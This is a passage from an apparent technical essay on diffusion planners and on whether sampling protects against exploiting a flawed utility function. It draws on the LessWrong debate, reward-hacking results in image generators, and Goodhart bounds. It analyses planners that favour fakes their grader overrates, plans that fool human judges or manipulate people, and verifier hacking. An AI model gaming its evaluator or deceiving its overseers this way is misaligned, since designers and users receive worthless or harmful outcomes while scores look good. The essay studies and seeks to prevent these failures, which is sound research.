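Every plan begins in the same state, so V(s₁) makes no difference. The advantage guide therefore amounts to the reward guide plus the value of the plan's final state. In the workshop, that final value would be low if the day's work had ruined the press.

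Foffano and colleagues weight plans in two ways. The first weight is the exponential of the plan's total advantage. The second is the product of 1/(1 + exp(−A)) over the steps, where A is the step's advantage. Each factor is at most 1, which limits the damage from an overestimated advantage. They prove that in both cases the guided samples follow a policy at least as good as the original, apart from an additional weight on the states visited. In the exponential version, that additional weight is the average of exp(A) over the policy's actions. Since advantages average to zero in every state, this weight favours states where the choice of action matters most. Chance partly decides which states the agent reaches, so the guided samples can still have better luck than the agent would in reality.

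They used the guided trajectories as practice data for a reinforcement learning agent and compared the agents' final returns:

| Source of practice data | HalfCheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential advantage guide | 4,865 | 3,794 | 3,329 |
| Bounded advantage guide | 4,642 | 3,845 | 3,268 |
| Reward guide | 4,188 | 3,778 | 3,354 |
| No utility guide | 3,879 | 3,489 | 3,347 |

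On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the exponential guide beat the reward guide by about 16%. On Walker, the differences between the three guides were small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper, the reward guide scored about the same as the exponential guide and beat the bounded guide by about 3%, a gap more than three times the reported spread. The gains of up to a factor of two in the paper's abstract are over methods that learn without a world model. The advantage guides depend on a learned value function, so any error in that function becomes part of the utility used to guide sampling.

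Recordings can also be too short. Diffuser can produce a longer plan by starting from a longer array of noise, but the plan may not be good. *Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion* (Chen, Hamed and colleagues, 2026) trained planners on maze recordings of 130 to 160 steps and tested them on goals up to 1,000 steps away. In the largest maze, Diffuser scored 14.1.

Their remedy begins by joining recorded trajectories into longer ones. A diffusion model generates a bridge from the end of one trajectory, the program searches for another trajectory that passes close to the bridge, and the model then generates a smoother connection between them. Other networks estimate the missing actions and rewards. After five rounds, the stitched trajectories were about 700 steps long, and the share of start and goal pairs they covered had risen from under 5% to over 65%.

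Seven rounds of stitching lengthened the recordings but raised Diffuser's score in the largest maze only to 23.0. Chen and colleagues therefore have the model plan at several scales. It first generates widely spaced waypoints, then fills in closer ones between each pair until it reaches single steps. One network handles all the scales, and a second uses the distance to the goal to estimate which scale to start with.

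| Planner and training data | Average over three mazes | Largest maze |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, short recordings | 45.7 | 14.1 |
| Diffuser, stitched recordings | 84.0 | 23.0 |
| Earlier hierarchical planner, stitched recordings | 113.0 | 56.4 |
| Chen and colleagues' planner, stitched recordings | 142.1 | 82.1 |

The gains were smaller outside the mazes. On a simulated kitchen task with recordings cut into ten-step pieces, the average score rose from 43.8 for Diffuser to 59.2 for the full method. On one walking robot, stitching barely changed Diffuser's score (54.4 before, 54.3 after), and the full method reached 60.5. The stitched recordings contain guesses about states, actions and rewards, so a planner trained on them can learn transitions that never occurred.

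### Diffusion with a known model

All these planners learn the score from recordings. Model-Based Diffusion (Pan et al.) needs no recordings because it computes the score from known dynamics and a known cost. Its target distribution is proportional to exp(−J/λ) over the trajectories that the dynamics allow, where J is the cost and λ is the temperature. This is the weighted distribution with a uniform base.

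The noise formula shows how. The score of a noisy plan depends only on the average clean plan that could have produced it, and importance sampling can estimate that average. The planner draws many candidates from a bell curve centred on h_i/√α_i with variance (1 − α_i)/α_i, runs their actions through the dynamics to get feasible trajectories h⁽ᵏ⁾, and computes

$$\bar h = \frac{\sum_k h^{(k)}\exp(-J(h^{(k)})/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(-J(h^{(k)})/\lambda)}, \qquad \nabla \log p_i(h_i) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\bar h - h_i}{1-\alpha_i}$$

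It then adds (1 − α_i) times the score to the plan and rescales the result. The h_i terms cancel, so the new plan is a rescaled h̄.

Each round is therefore a path integral control update, and the match is exact when the controller uses its current plan as the base. Pan and colleagues describe the one-round case as the cross-entropy method, but that method normally gives its best candidates equal weight, so the exponential average is closer to path integral control. Diffusion adds the schedule that narrows the noise from round to round.

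Ordinary diffusion models add noise after each step to keep their samples varied. Model-Based Diffusion leaves this noise out because Pan and colleagues want a plan from the most probable region, not a random draw from the whole distribution. They use a sampling method for the same purpose as argmax planning.

They compared it with other methods on simulated robots. The rewards are averages per step:

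| Task | Path integral control | Reinforcement learning | Model-Based Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 1.59 | 2.31 |
| Running humanoid | 0.59 | 1.80 | 2.92 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | −0.13 | −0.63 | 0.67 |

The path integral controller used the same number of samples and rounds, which suggests that the noise schedule accounts for much of the difference. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less direct because reinforcement learning produced a policy that can react to surprises, while Model-Based Diffusion produced one fixed sequence of commands, and the simulator behaved exactly as the planner had predicted.

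The method can use recordings if they exist, even poor ones. For a car in a U-shaped maze, where random plans rarely reach the goal, Pan and colleagues supplied a rough path from a planner with simplified dynamics. The car could not follow this path exactly, but the path was close enough for the sampler to turn it into a feasible route.

### Speed and quality

Denoising is slow because each plan needs many runs of the network. Janner and colleagues speed this up by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising that, instead of starting from pure noise. On one of the walking robots, this let them use a tenth of the usual number of denoising steps with little loss of performance. Foffano and colleagues still call generation time the key limitation of diffusion models for this purpose.

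Model-Based Diffusion took 30 seconds to plan for the running humanoid, about the same as path integral control with equal sampling. Reinforcement learning took three and a half minutes to train, but it only has to train once, and its policy then chooses actions almost immediately. For the T-shaped block, Model-Based Diffusion took about ten and a half minutes and reinforcement learning took 67. These times are for planning in advance, whereas the path integral controller on the one-fifth-scale car replanned 40 times a second.

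Balim and colleagues ran MPDiffuser on the onboard computer of a four-legged robot, with only one candidate plan at a time. When told to walk at 0.5 metres per second, the robot averaged 0.55, compared with 0.74 under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A small network estimated both averages from the movement of the joints.

On the nine D4RL walking datasets, the closest comparison with tree search is the search-based Trajectory Transformer.

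| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diffuser | 77.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 77.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 |
| Diffuser with local manifold projection | 82.8 |
| MPDiffuser, planner alone | 82.7 |
| MPDiffuser, one plan | 84.9 |
| MPDiffuser, best of 64 plans | 85.1 |

Differences of a point or two in this table mean little. Balim and colleagues list Diffuser at 75.3 on the same datasets, 2.2 points below the score in the original Diffuser paper. MPDiffuser's planner alone achieved most of its lead over Diffuser. Adding the dynamics model raised the score by 2.2 points, and ranking 64 plans instead of generating one raised it by another 0.2.

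## Does sampling stop a planner from exploiting its utility function?

The experiments with diffusion planners measured success by rewards that the simulator computed correctly, so they can't show what such a planner does when its utility function is wrong. The LessWrong debate, which began with pictures of faces, was about that case.

### Two ways to make a face

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI that pursued most of them but lacked an important one could bring about a worthless future. Katja Grace, who also studies AI risk, replied in 2022 by asking whether machine learning makes that kind of error with human faces. Image generators had learned to produce convincing faces from examples, although nobody can write down exactly what a face is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was unimpressed: "wake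 me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

Readers then disagreed about what a maximally facelike image would be. In *All of DaemonicSigil's Comments + Replies*, DaemonicSigil took Soares to mean the picture that scores highest with a discriminator, a network that judges whether a picture shows a face. A generator, the network that makes the pictures, would instead give its highest probability to some common sort of face. DaemonicSigil predicted, without having tried it, that the discriminator's highest-scoring picture would look at least as inhuman as the output of DeepDream, a 2015 program that filled photographs with eyes and animal heads by altering them to strengthen an image classifier's responses.

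A program can search for the image that the discriminator scores highest as a face by starting from any image and repeatedly making small pixel changes that raise the score. The discriminator learned only enough to tell faces from the other pictures in its training data. Its training did not constrain the scores of images that no camera would produce, and the search soon reaches such images. A diffusion model trained on faces instead moves noise, step by step, towards what its training pictures make probable, so the result resembles them.

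Jacob Cannell, who defended Grace's analogy, thought Soares had misunderstood how the new generators work. He took Soares to be implying that nobody had yet optimised hard enough to reach the grotesque image. But pushing a diffusion model harder, with more capacity and training data, makes its faces more realistic.

One of Cannell's opponents gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator and the discriminator learns to catch it. If only the generator keeps learning, it eventually finds a defect in the discriminator and exploits it. Cannell asked why anyone would stop training the discriminator, and added that diffusion models don't have this instability. His opponent answered that people avoid doing that because they know it fails, which was the point of the example. It illustrates what happens when a powerful optimiser is run against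 a model that isn't reliable outside its training data.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell proposed that future agents would plan much as diffusion models make pictures. His case has five steps:

1. A diffusion planner draws from P(trajectory | target). The generator supplies realistic trajectories, and the discriminator recognises the ones that meet the target.
2. Extra computing power spent on the generator, or on drawing samples, makes the trajectories more realistic. It doesn't drive them towards the discriminator's mistakes.
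3. A better discriminator steers the samples to the target more reliably.
4. If the discriminator gets too much weight, the planner produces an unrealistic plan, which fails but isn't dangerous.
5. The dangerous failure is a realistic plan for a bad future. It happens when the discriminator is too weak to tell good futures from bad ones, and developers can prevent it by improving the generator and the discriminator together.

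His example of the last failure is an image model that returns a lifelike picture of a corpse when someone asks for a happy child. He was optimistic about preventing it because networks could recognise images better than people could, at least in some domains, well before any network could generate realistic ones. If the same holds for plans, judging a future should be easier than producing a realistic plan for it.

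### Guidance still applies pressure

A critic accepted that an unguided model trained on faces doesn't optimise for faces, but said this makes it a poor comparison for a planner. A planner has to achieve something, the critic argued, so it needs guidance, which pushes it towards a high score. The generator only restrains that push by keeping the samples typical. The critic compared this to training a language model to write good essays with a KL penalty for departing from ordinary text. Cannell replied that nobody gets a good essay by optimising an essay score alone. In his view, the writer has to sample from the distribution of essays, conditioned on their being good, which requires being able both to produce typical essays and to judge whether they are good.

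Bayes' rule shows how much each of them has right. If y is the event that a trajectory meets the target, then

$$P(h \mid y) = \frac{p_0(h)\,P(y \mid h)}{P(y)}$$

Conditioning on y gives the weighted distribution with log P(y|h) as the utility and a temperature of 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so this utility can't exceed zero, and a fake can gain very little over an ordinary success. Suppose a discriminator gives a normal face a 90% chance of being a face and a grotesque image 99.99%. Conditioning raises the probability of the grotesque image relative to the normal face by a factor of only 1.11. If the generator makes such images a billion times less often than normal faces, sampling will still almost never produce one.

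A guidance scale of s raises P(y|h) to the power s, at least for clean images. The factor favoring the grotesque image is only 2.9 at a scale of 10 and about 37,000 at 100, far too small to overcome odds of a billion to one. At 200 it reaches 1.4 billion, and the grotesque image becomes more likely than the normal face. Cannell knew about this effect and mentioned Disco Diffusion, an early image program whose attempts at people mostly failed, partly because the discriminator had too much weight. He considered that weight a badly chosen setting, comparable to building a good AI and then crippling it.

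That answer works for P(trajectory | target). But Cannell also expected an advanced planner's discriminator to output a single utility number, and utilities needn't have a ceiling near the score of an ordinary success. The workshop's fakes already score higher than its diamonds, and a still higher score would give them more weight. The ceiling that protects the face generator comes from asking whether the target is met, and a diffusion planner loses that ceiling when someone asks for as much utility as possible.

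### An unrealistic plan can still do harm

Cannell's fourth step relies on a difference between pictures and plans that is easy to miss in the analogy. A grotesque picture is only displayed, whereas a robot carries out the first action of its plan before finding out whether the rest is possible. The Decision Transformer agent in the driving experiment crashed this way because it acted as if the car in front would keep moving. An agent that replans after each step will recover from many unrealistic plans, but not from one whose first action is irreversible.

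### Good futures may be unusual

The critic who compared guidance to a KL penalty also thought that keeping samples typical would limit a planner. It works for faces because faces are common in the training pictures. The critic proposed a test: train a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then use a classifier to guide it towards faces. The critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get and that most would be nightmarish. The critic argued that most good futures would likewise look strange to us now, so a planner held close to the familiar couldn't reach them. Because the world model is imperfect, the planner would in practice be held close to familiar plans and couldn't do anything very different from what people have done before.

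A similar objection concerned planners that learn from human behaviour. A model that learns only P(action humans would take | world state) may act faster and more cheaply than people, but it will copy their mistakes and never find a plan that no person would have thought of.

Cannell replied to both objections that a learned world model can generate the training trajectories, so they needn't come from people. The planner then retrains on its own simulated futures and gradually learns to do new things. Its world model would also include a model of the planner itself, so it would predict its own future actions. He acknowledged that this increasingly biases the trajectories towards the target, but thought developers could correct for the bias. He also thought some bias is necessary, because otherwise the planner would use most of its computation on futures nobody wants.

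This answer lets the planner do something new again by changing the base distribution, but the old base distribution was what kept the fakes rare. This is why the workshop planner that kept revising its self-prediction ended up making mostly fakes. Cannell's correction would have to remove the bias towards overrated plans while keeping the bias towards good ones, and he didn't explain how to tell overrated plans from good ones.

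### Judges can be fooled

The same critic expected bad outcomes even if developers replaced the discriminator with many perfectly diligent human labellers, unless something else held the optimisation back. Someone who asks an AI for something very difficult has to make sure that faking it is at least as hard as doing it. Otherwise the AI may deliver an impressive front with nothing behind it. Judging a plan is even harder than judging a result, because the labellers also have to predict where the plan leads. DaemonicSigil made the related point that training on human feedback rewards an AI for finding actions that look good to a casual observer but bad on closer inspection.

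Cannell asked why the AI would build Potemkin villages at all. He suspected that the critic was assuming a deceptive AI, which he hoped to catch by testing it inside a sealed simulation. No deception is needed, though. Suppose a planner samples perfectly from the futures that its discriminator accepts, and that the discriminator accepts 99% of the real successes and just 0.1% of everything else:

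| Share of generated futures that really meet the target | Share of accepted futures that are fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| One in a million | 99.9% |

In every row of the table, the discriminator is equally accurate and the planner doesn't search for its errors. Only the difficulty of the task changes. For the one-in-a-million target, keeping fakes below 1% of accepted futures would require the discriminator to accept at most about one failure in a hundred million. Real errors won't be spread so evenly, and fakes of a difficult result may themselves be rare. But the table makes Cannell's advice to improve both networks together somewhat more specific. The discriminator's false acceptance rate has to fall as fast as the targets get harder, even if the discriminator already keeps up with the generator's realism.

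DaemonicSigil suggested a partial defence against plans that succeed by manipulating people. The planner evaluates each plan twice, and the second time it adds random noise to the predicted behaviour of the humans in its world model. A plan that works only if certain people react in exactly the right way will fail the second evaluation, and the planner discards it. This wouldn't catch a fake that fools nearly everyone, such as a good glass imitation.

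Cannell also proposed getting ground truth from simulated brains and a detailed understanding of how brains assign value, rather than from human labellers. He favoured simpler targets too, such as human empowerment. And he saw no reason why imperfect planning should lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones, since an AI whose world model was too poor to judge outcomes could hardly be superintelligent. This last reply overlooks the effect of selection. Before selecting anything, the planner may well be as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it, but a high score is some evidence that it has overrated that plan.

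### New situations

Another participant asked how far anyone would trust Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a description quite unlike those it was trained on. It would produce something, but users have to experiment with wording to get what they want. The participant thought that a general intelligence would meet larger changes of circumstance than an image generator does, and that its mistakes would do far more harm. The participant also worried that a model trained to imitate people might learn what looks human to its evaluators instead of what people would do. Training doesn't push face generators toward such deception, because making faces is much easier than planning to deceive.

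Cannell thought the size of the shift was mostly conjecture. He agreed that a planner reaches unfamiliar futures as it becomes more capable, and he proposed continually retraining the discriminator on them. If retraining after deployment would come too late, developers could do it beforehand in a sealed simulation, where they can generate and judge many more plans than they execute. He also noted that deception hadn't appeared in agents trained by imitation to play Minecraft.

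The disagreement is partly about what recognition tests measure. A network can be better than people at labelling ordinary photographs and still give confident wrong answers to images chosen to mislead it. DaemonicSigil considered it almost certain that, with current deep learning, a network trained to imitate a utility function over complicated inputs would badly overrate many of them. Better recognition of ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator can correctly score the futures a planner sends it. Retraining the discriminator on new futures helps more, provided the judges can label them correctly.

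### Competition from tree search

Even if diffusion planners are safer, developers may prefer planners that perform better. One commenter called diffusion planning "complete trash" compared with Monte Carlo tree search at finding rare, valuable possibilities. Tree search builds a branching set of action sequences, scores them, and mostly explores the branches that have scored well so far. The commenter added that this is also why tree search falls into the adversarial examples of most world models.

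Cannell replied that tree search doesn't scale the way neural networks do, so it won't matter for general AI. Diffuser and the search-based Trajectory Transformer did about equally well on the walking robots, but that can't settle the question, because those tasks reward competent movement at every step and don't require finding a rare, valuable plan. On tasks that do require it, the commenter's claim and the safety argument rest on the same fact. A sampler seldom reaches improbable trajectories, so it misses the ones that would succeed as well as the ones that score well without being good.

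### The ThermodynamicBot exchange

The thread that produced ThermodynamicBot began when someone asked why an AI's goals must withstand adversarial inputs if nobody is attacking it. The commenter who later proposed the bot answered that the agent's own planner acts as the attacker. A typical agent uses one network to suggest actions, another to predict their results and a third to score them. Together, they in effect search for whatever the third network scores too highly.

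An objector replied that people don't plan by evaluating every possible plan and choosing the best, but build on strategies that have worked before. ThermodynamicBot was a precise design meant to resolve the disagreement, and the two came to agree about it. The objector accepted that if an agent in effect passes every history through U(h) and samples from the exponentially weighted result, then "of course you need U(h) to be adversarially robust".

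The objector instead suggested learning a generator of histories and tuning it on histories that turned out well. The agent would draw a few possibilities, evaluate them and choose a good one. The generator would mostly propose histories similar to those that had worked, and the evaluations are most accurate for such histories. The objector bet that if you drew 10,000 images from a good face generator and kept the five that a fallible face classifier scored highest, all five would still be real faces. The bot's proposer agreed with this prediction.

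The method's safety depends on how rarely the generator produces something that fools the classifier. If it does so once in a million draws, a batch of 10,000 contains such an image about 1% of the time. The proposer suggested that if forcing the generator to make an adversarial example takes n bits of optimisation, slightly less than n bits should be safe. One in a million is about 20 bits. A planner that used 19 bits, or half a million draws, would still get an adversarial example in 39% of its batches. Each bit of margin roughly halves the risk, so reducing it to 1% takes nearly seven bits of margin. At 1% per decision, the chance of at least one adversarial example reaches 63% after a hundred decisions.

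The objector also argued that an agent with a better generator needs fewer draws. If one proposal in a thousand is good, the agent needs about 4,600 draws to be 99% sure of getting a good one. If one in ten is good, it needs only 44. With fakes still at one in a million, the chance of drawing one drops from about 0.5% to 0.004%. This is a good argument for filtered sampling, but it assumes that the better generator makes no more fakes than the old one.

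The bot's proposer doubted that sampling would stop it from exploiting its utility function. A neural network trained to approximate the bot's sampling would miss some plans that a full search would find, including some adversarial ones, but more training would help it find adversarial plans as well as good ones. "Why should we be so lucky", the proposer asked, that all the errors happen to cancel? For sampling to be safe in this way, the network would have to miss the plans that the utility function wrongly scores highly, but still find the plans that people want.

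The objector had a reason to expect that the generator would rarely propose some of the plans the utility function wrongly rewards. Suppose an agent learns to earn money by doing tasks, and its utility function would also reward counterfeit money. If the agent never counterfeited money during training, it was never rewarded for doing so, and nothing strengthened its tendency to think of counterfeiting. The generator and the utility function were trained on the same history, and the generator learned to propose only what that history contained.

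The proposer replied with a case in which the generator learns from more than the rewards it received. In an actor-critic agent, one network (the actor) chooses actions and learns from the judgements of another (the critic). If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, its signals will push the actor towards blueness. If the agent is then placed in a room with a bucket of blue paint, it may well paint the diamonds, even though no blue paint appeared in training, because a capable actor can combine what it knows about paint with what it learned about blue. So the blind spots are likely to coincide most in an agent that repeats familiar plans, and less in one that is good at inventing new ones.

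### Turner's case against optimising a grader

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued that the whole debate assumed a bad design, in which an agent aims to find the plan that its grader, the part that evaluates plans, rates highest. Such an agent spends effort looking for plans that fool the grader, and its designers spend more effort hardening the grader against that search. Turner wrote that if he himself chose the highest-rated of all possible plans, which is called argmax planning, he would have to consider the most terrifying ideas imaginable and be sure of rating none of them unusually highly. He also thought an AI without argmax planning would beat a rival that used it, because closing off large parts of the search saves resources. A commenter had warned him that the rival would win.

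In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that values needn't withstand a search for plans that exploit them. His central claim is that values direct the search and are not what the search tries to satisfy. On this account, valuing doing well at school means that, in a range of situations, something in a person's thinking favours actions that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. Such an influence can be imperfect and still work, because many courses of action lead to good grades. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would also avoid inputs likely to corrupt its values, as people do to some extent. If a genie offered a book optimised to convince its readers that it contained the solution to AI alignment, a sensible reader would distrust the book however convincing it was.

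The bot's proposer answered with the example of "Liemonds", fakes that an agent's values count as diamonds. The agent can think about one of three things: what other, possibly hostile, superintelligences would tell it, how to make diamonds, or how to make Liemonds. It rejects the first because those superintelligences might manipulate it. It then notices that Liemonds are easier to make than diamonds, so it plans to make vast numbers of them. Reflection doesn't help, because the designers regard Liemonds as an error but the agent, judging by its own values, has no reason to.

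The objector, who shared Turner's view, thought that the agent would never reach that comparison, because it uses its planner to work out how to get diamonds, not how to get the highest score. It looks for the answer in books, experiments and advice from jewellers, which contain far more information about diamonds than about Liemonds. Its early successes produce real diamonds and strengthen the habits that led to them. Liemonds require a different process, so nobody makes them by accident while trying to make diamonds.

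The proposer compared this to a person who cares about saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so that a computer can later run their minds. Evolution never selected for this, and it does nothing for genetic fitness, since the saved people have no genes. People still think of it because they can reason from what they value to new ways of getting it. The proposer also doubted that closing off parts of the search would be enough, because a good searcher would still find one of the remaining options, just as it could find one of the five needles left in a haystack after training removed 995 of 1,000.

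Turner's distinction shows that an agent that wants diamonds needn't study its own grader for weaknesses, though the proposer didn't claim that it would. But an agent that compares ways of making diamonds needs some test of what counts as a diamond, and if Liemonds pass that test, being easier to make will count in their favour. Turner's agent is therefore safe only as long as nothing leads it to propose Liemonds, so its safety depends on the proposal distribution, as with filtered sampling. The haystack example suggests that this protection weakens as the agent's search gets broader.

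### What happened to the image generators

Engineers have since done roughly what the debaters imagined with image generators. They attach a learned score to a diffusion model and either train the model to raise the score or use the score to choose among samples. In the resulting failure, usually called reward hacking, the score goes up while the pictures get worse by the standard it was supposed to measure.

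In 2023 Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion by reinforcement learning, using a method called DDPO. When they rewarded it for pictures that are hard to compress, it eventually lost all recognisable content and produced noise. In another test, they used a model that can describe images to judge whether each picture showed the requested number of animals. Stable Diffusion learned to write something resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. The noise is the kind of conspicuous failure that Cannell expected from too much weight on the score. The written numbers are closer to a Potemkin village, because the picture is still recognisable but the judging model wrongly counts it as correct.

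Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method of the same general kind, gives some evidence that staying near the base distribution protects picture quality even when the score rises a lot. It trained a version of Stable Diffusion on a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Picture quality stayed about the same when training included a KL penalty, which keeps the model near the base distribution, but fell when training reached a similar accuracy without it. When the reward was instead a learned model of human taste, leaving out the penalty made the pictures for a given prompt increasingly alike. However, the accuracy target was easy to reach from that base, since the original model already got most of the pictures right.

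The experiment closest to the objector's bet involves no training. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated many pictures from different starting noise and kept those that a scoring model rated highest. Choosing by an aesthetic score made the pictures match their prompts less well, and on a standard collection of image categories, choosing by a classifier reduced the variety of the results. The researchers called this verifier hacking. The objector was right that the selected pictures wouldn't be grotesque, but they shifted towards whatever the scorer rated highly.

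The same kind of selection can hurt planners, as it did the diffusion planner on the pendulum task when its ranker chose among more than eight plans.

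## How strength of selection magnifies errors in the utility function

The workshop planner, like the pendulum planner, first gets better and then worse as selection gets stronger. The workshop example is small enough to work out exactly.

Glass fakes are worth nothing to the designer, so their true utility is 0, the same as doing nothing. A day of diamonds has a true utility of 5, so expected true utility is five times the probability of diamonds.

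| Temperature | Average score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (no weighting) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 2.40 |
| 1.86 | 5.00 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 11.36 | 0.41 |
| Near zero | 12 | 0 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but true utility peaks at a temperature of about 1.86. At T = 1, the designer is worse off than with a planner that ignores utility.

To see why the peak is there, differentiate the log of the weighted distribution with respect to 1/T:

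$$\frac{d\log p^*(h)}{d(1/T)} = U(h) - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[U]$$

As selection gets stronger, a trajectory gains probability only while its score is above the current average. Diamonds score 5, so they gain until the average reaches 5 and lose after that. Writing V for true utility, multiplying by p*(h)V(h) and summing gives a general rule:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[V]}{d(1/T)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{p^*}(U, V)$$

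The covariance is positive when trajectories with high scores also tend to have high true utility. It has to be positive under the weighted distribution, not just under the base distribution. In the workshop, it is 2.2 under the base distribution and −2.6 under the weighted distribution at T = 1. A designer who checked the utility function on ordinary days would find that it tracked true utility well, but would learn nothing about the days a strongly selecting planner would choose.

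Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a similar result for AIs in complex environments. They give conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective leads to catastrophe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also yields valuable outcomes.

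### How much probability a bad trajectory can gain

Designers rarely know which trajectories their utility function overrates, but they may know that such trajectories are rare. If the highest and lowest utilities differ by R, then for any set C of trajectories

$$p^*(C) \le \exp(R/T)\,p_0(C)$$

No trajectory in C has a weight above exp(U_max/T). The normalising constant Z is the average weight under the base, so it is at least exp(U_min/T). Dividing the first limit by the second proves the bound.

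In the workshop, R is 12. At T = 5, weighting can multiply the probability of fakes by at most 11, which gives a bound of 1.1%, and the exact probability is 0.9%. At T = 2, the bound is 40% and the exact probability is 16%. At T = 1, the bound is 163, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. In general, the bound is useless once R/T reaches log(1/p₀(C)), which for the fakes happens when T falls to 1.74.

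It is also useless if utility has no ceiling, and it weakens quickly as plans get longer. When utility adds up over five workshop days, R is 60, and even at T = 5 the factor is about 163,000, although the real chance of any fakes in those five days is still under 5%. It also needs an estimate of p₀(C), which is hard to get for a kind of trajectory nobody has thought of.

Best-of-n has a simpler limit that doesn't depend on the range of utility. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the best-of-n distribution as the base distribution multiplied by nQⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of the base that scores no higher than the given trajectory. Since Q is at most 1, best-of-n can't make any set of trajectories more than n times as likely as it is under the base. With 100 draws, the workshop's fakes can't exceed 10%, and they reach 9.5%.

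### Errors that follow a bell curve

The fakes are a single large error. A learned utility function also makes many small errors, which do much less harm. Suppose the proxy is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is an error that is independent of V under the base distribution. The weight is then the product of exp(V/T) and exp(X/T), so the error doesn't change how true utility is distributed among the sampled trajectories. At any temperature, the planner gets as much true utility as it would with a perfect utility function.

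Suppose V follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, and X follows one with mean 0 and variance e. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(V/T) moves its mean by v/T and leaves its shape alone, as it did for the pressure setting in the diffusion example. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[V] = m + \frac{v}{T}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[U] = m + \frac{v+e}{T}$$

When the planner's score rises, true utility rises by v/(v + e) times as much. If v is 4 and e is 1, a planner at T = 1 gains 5 points of score and 4 of true utility. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same ratio for a plan selected by its score.

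The error does waste some of the movement away from the base. The KL divergence K is (v + e)/(2T²), and eliminating T gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[V] - m = v\sqrt{\frac{2K}{v+e}}$$

With the same variances, a divergence of 2 nats raises true utility by 3.6 points, compared with 4 if there were no error. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence, but true utility never starts to fall, however strongly the planner selects. True utility does fall in the workshop because the errors there aren't independent and all occur on trajectories that are worth nothing.

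### Rare, enormous errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve but more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with positive t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, there is another distribution with as high an average score and as small a KL divergence from the first as you like.

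To illustrate their construction, suppose the chance that a plan scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. One plan in a billion then scores above 1,000, and those plans average 1,500 points. Raising their probability to 1%, while keeping everything else in proportion, increases the overall average by about 15 points with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Plans above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and raising that to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. For a bell curve with the same variance, that increase would require a divergence of 150 nats.

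KL divergence allows this because it averages the log of the probability ratio over the new distribution. Making some plans ten million times more likely adds little to the divergence if those plans still have a total probability of only 1%.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity returns to its base value as the divergence from the base distribution approaches zero. So if the extreme scores are errors and true utility has a light tail, a planner can have an enormous proxy score while staying close to the base distribution and gaining almost no true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

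The language-model version of these results assumes that each action has a deterministic result and that the score depends only on the finished text, but it does not assume independence. It shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. The exact weighted distribution has a more basic problem when the score is heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite at every temperature and there is no distribution to sample.

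The results also don't depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold. If error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true utility returns to its base value as the threshold rises.

They also have a reassuring theorem that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if error and true utility are independent, both are light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit. As stated, this is slightly too broad. An error whose tail shrinks like e^(−x) is light-tailed by their definition, but as T falls to 1, the average error grows without limit, while the average of a normally distributed true utility rises by only v. Below T = 1, the weighted distribution doesn't exist. The theorem needs tails thinner than any exponential, which they assume in the corresponding result for thresholds.

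Independence matters more than the exact tail. In their counterexample, true utility follows a bell curve with variance 1. The proxy has bell-shaped error of variance 4 when true utility lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true utility. Yet a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre plan with a lucky error, so true utility stays bounded however high the threshold. (They give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the highest scores still favour the upper end of the noisy range.)

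Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of real reward models, networks trained to predict which answer people would prefer. They used one called Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly bell-shaped. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one that beat the average by only 1.9 points. The string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, though a better search might find worse strings, and a light-tailed score doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error.

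A ceiling on the score rules out the extreme case but can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the rewards, the program has no incentive to account for the full size of huge gains or losses.

### Retraining on weighted samples

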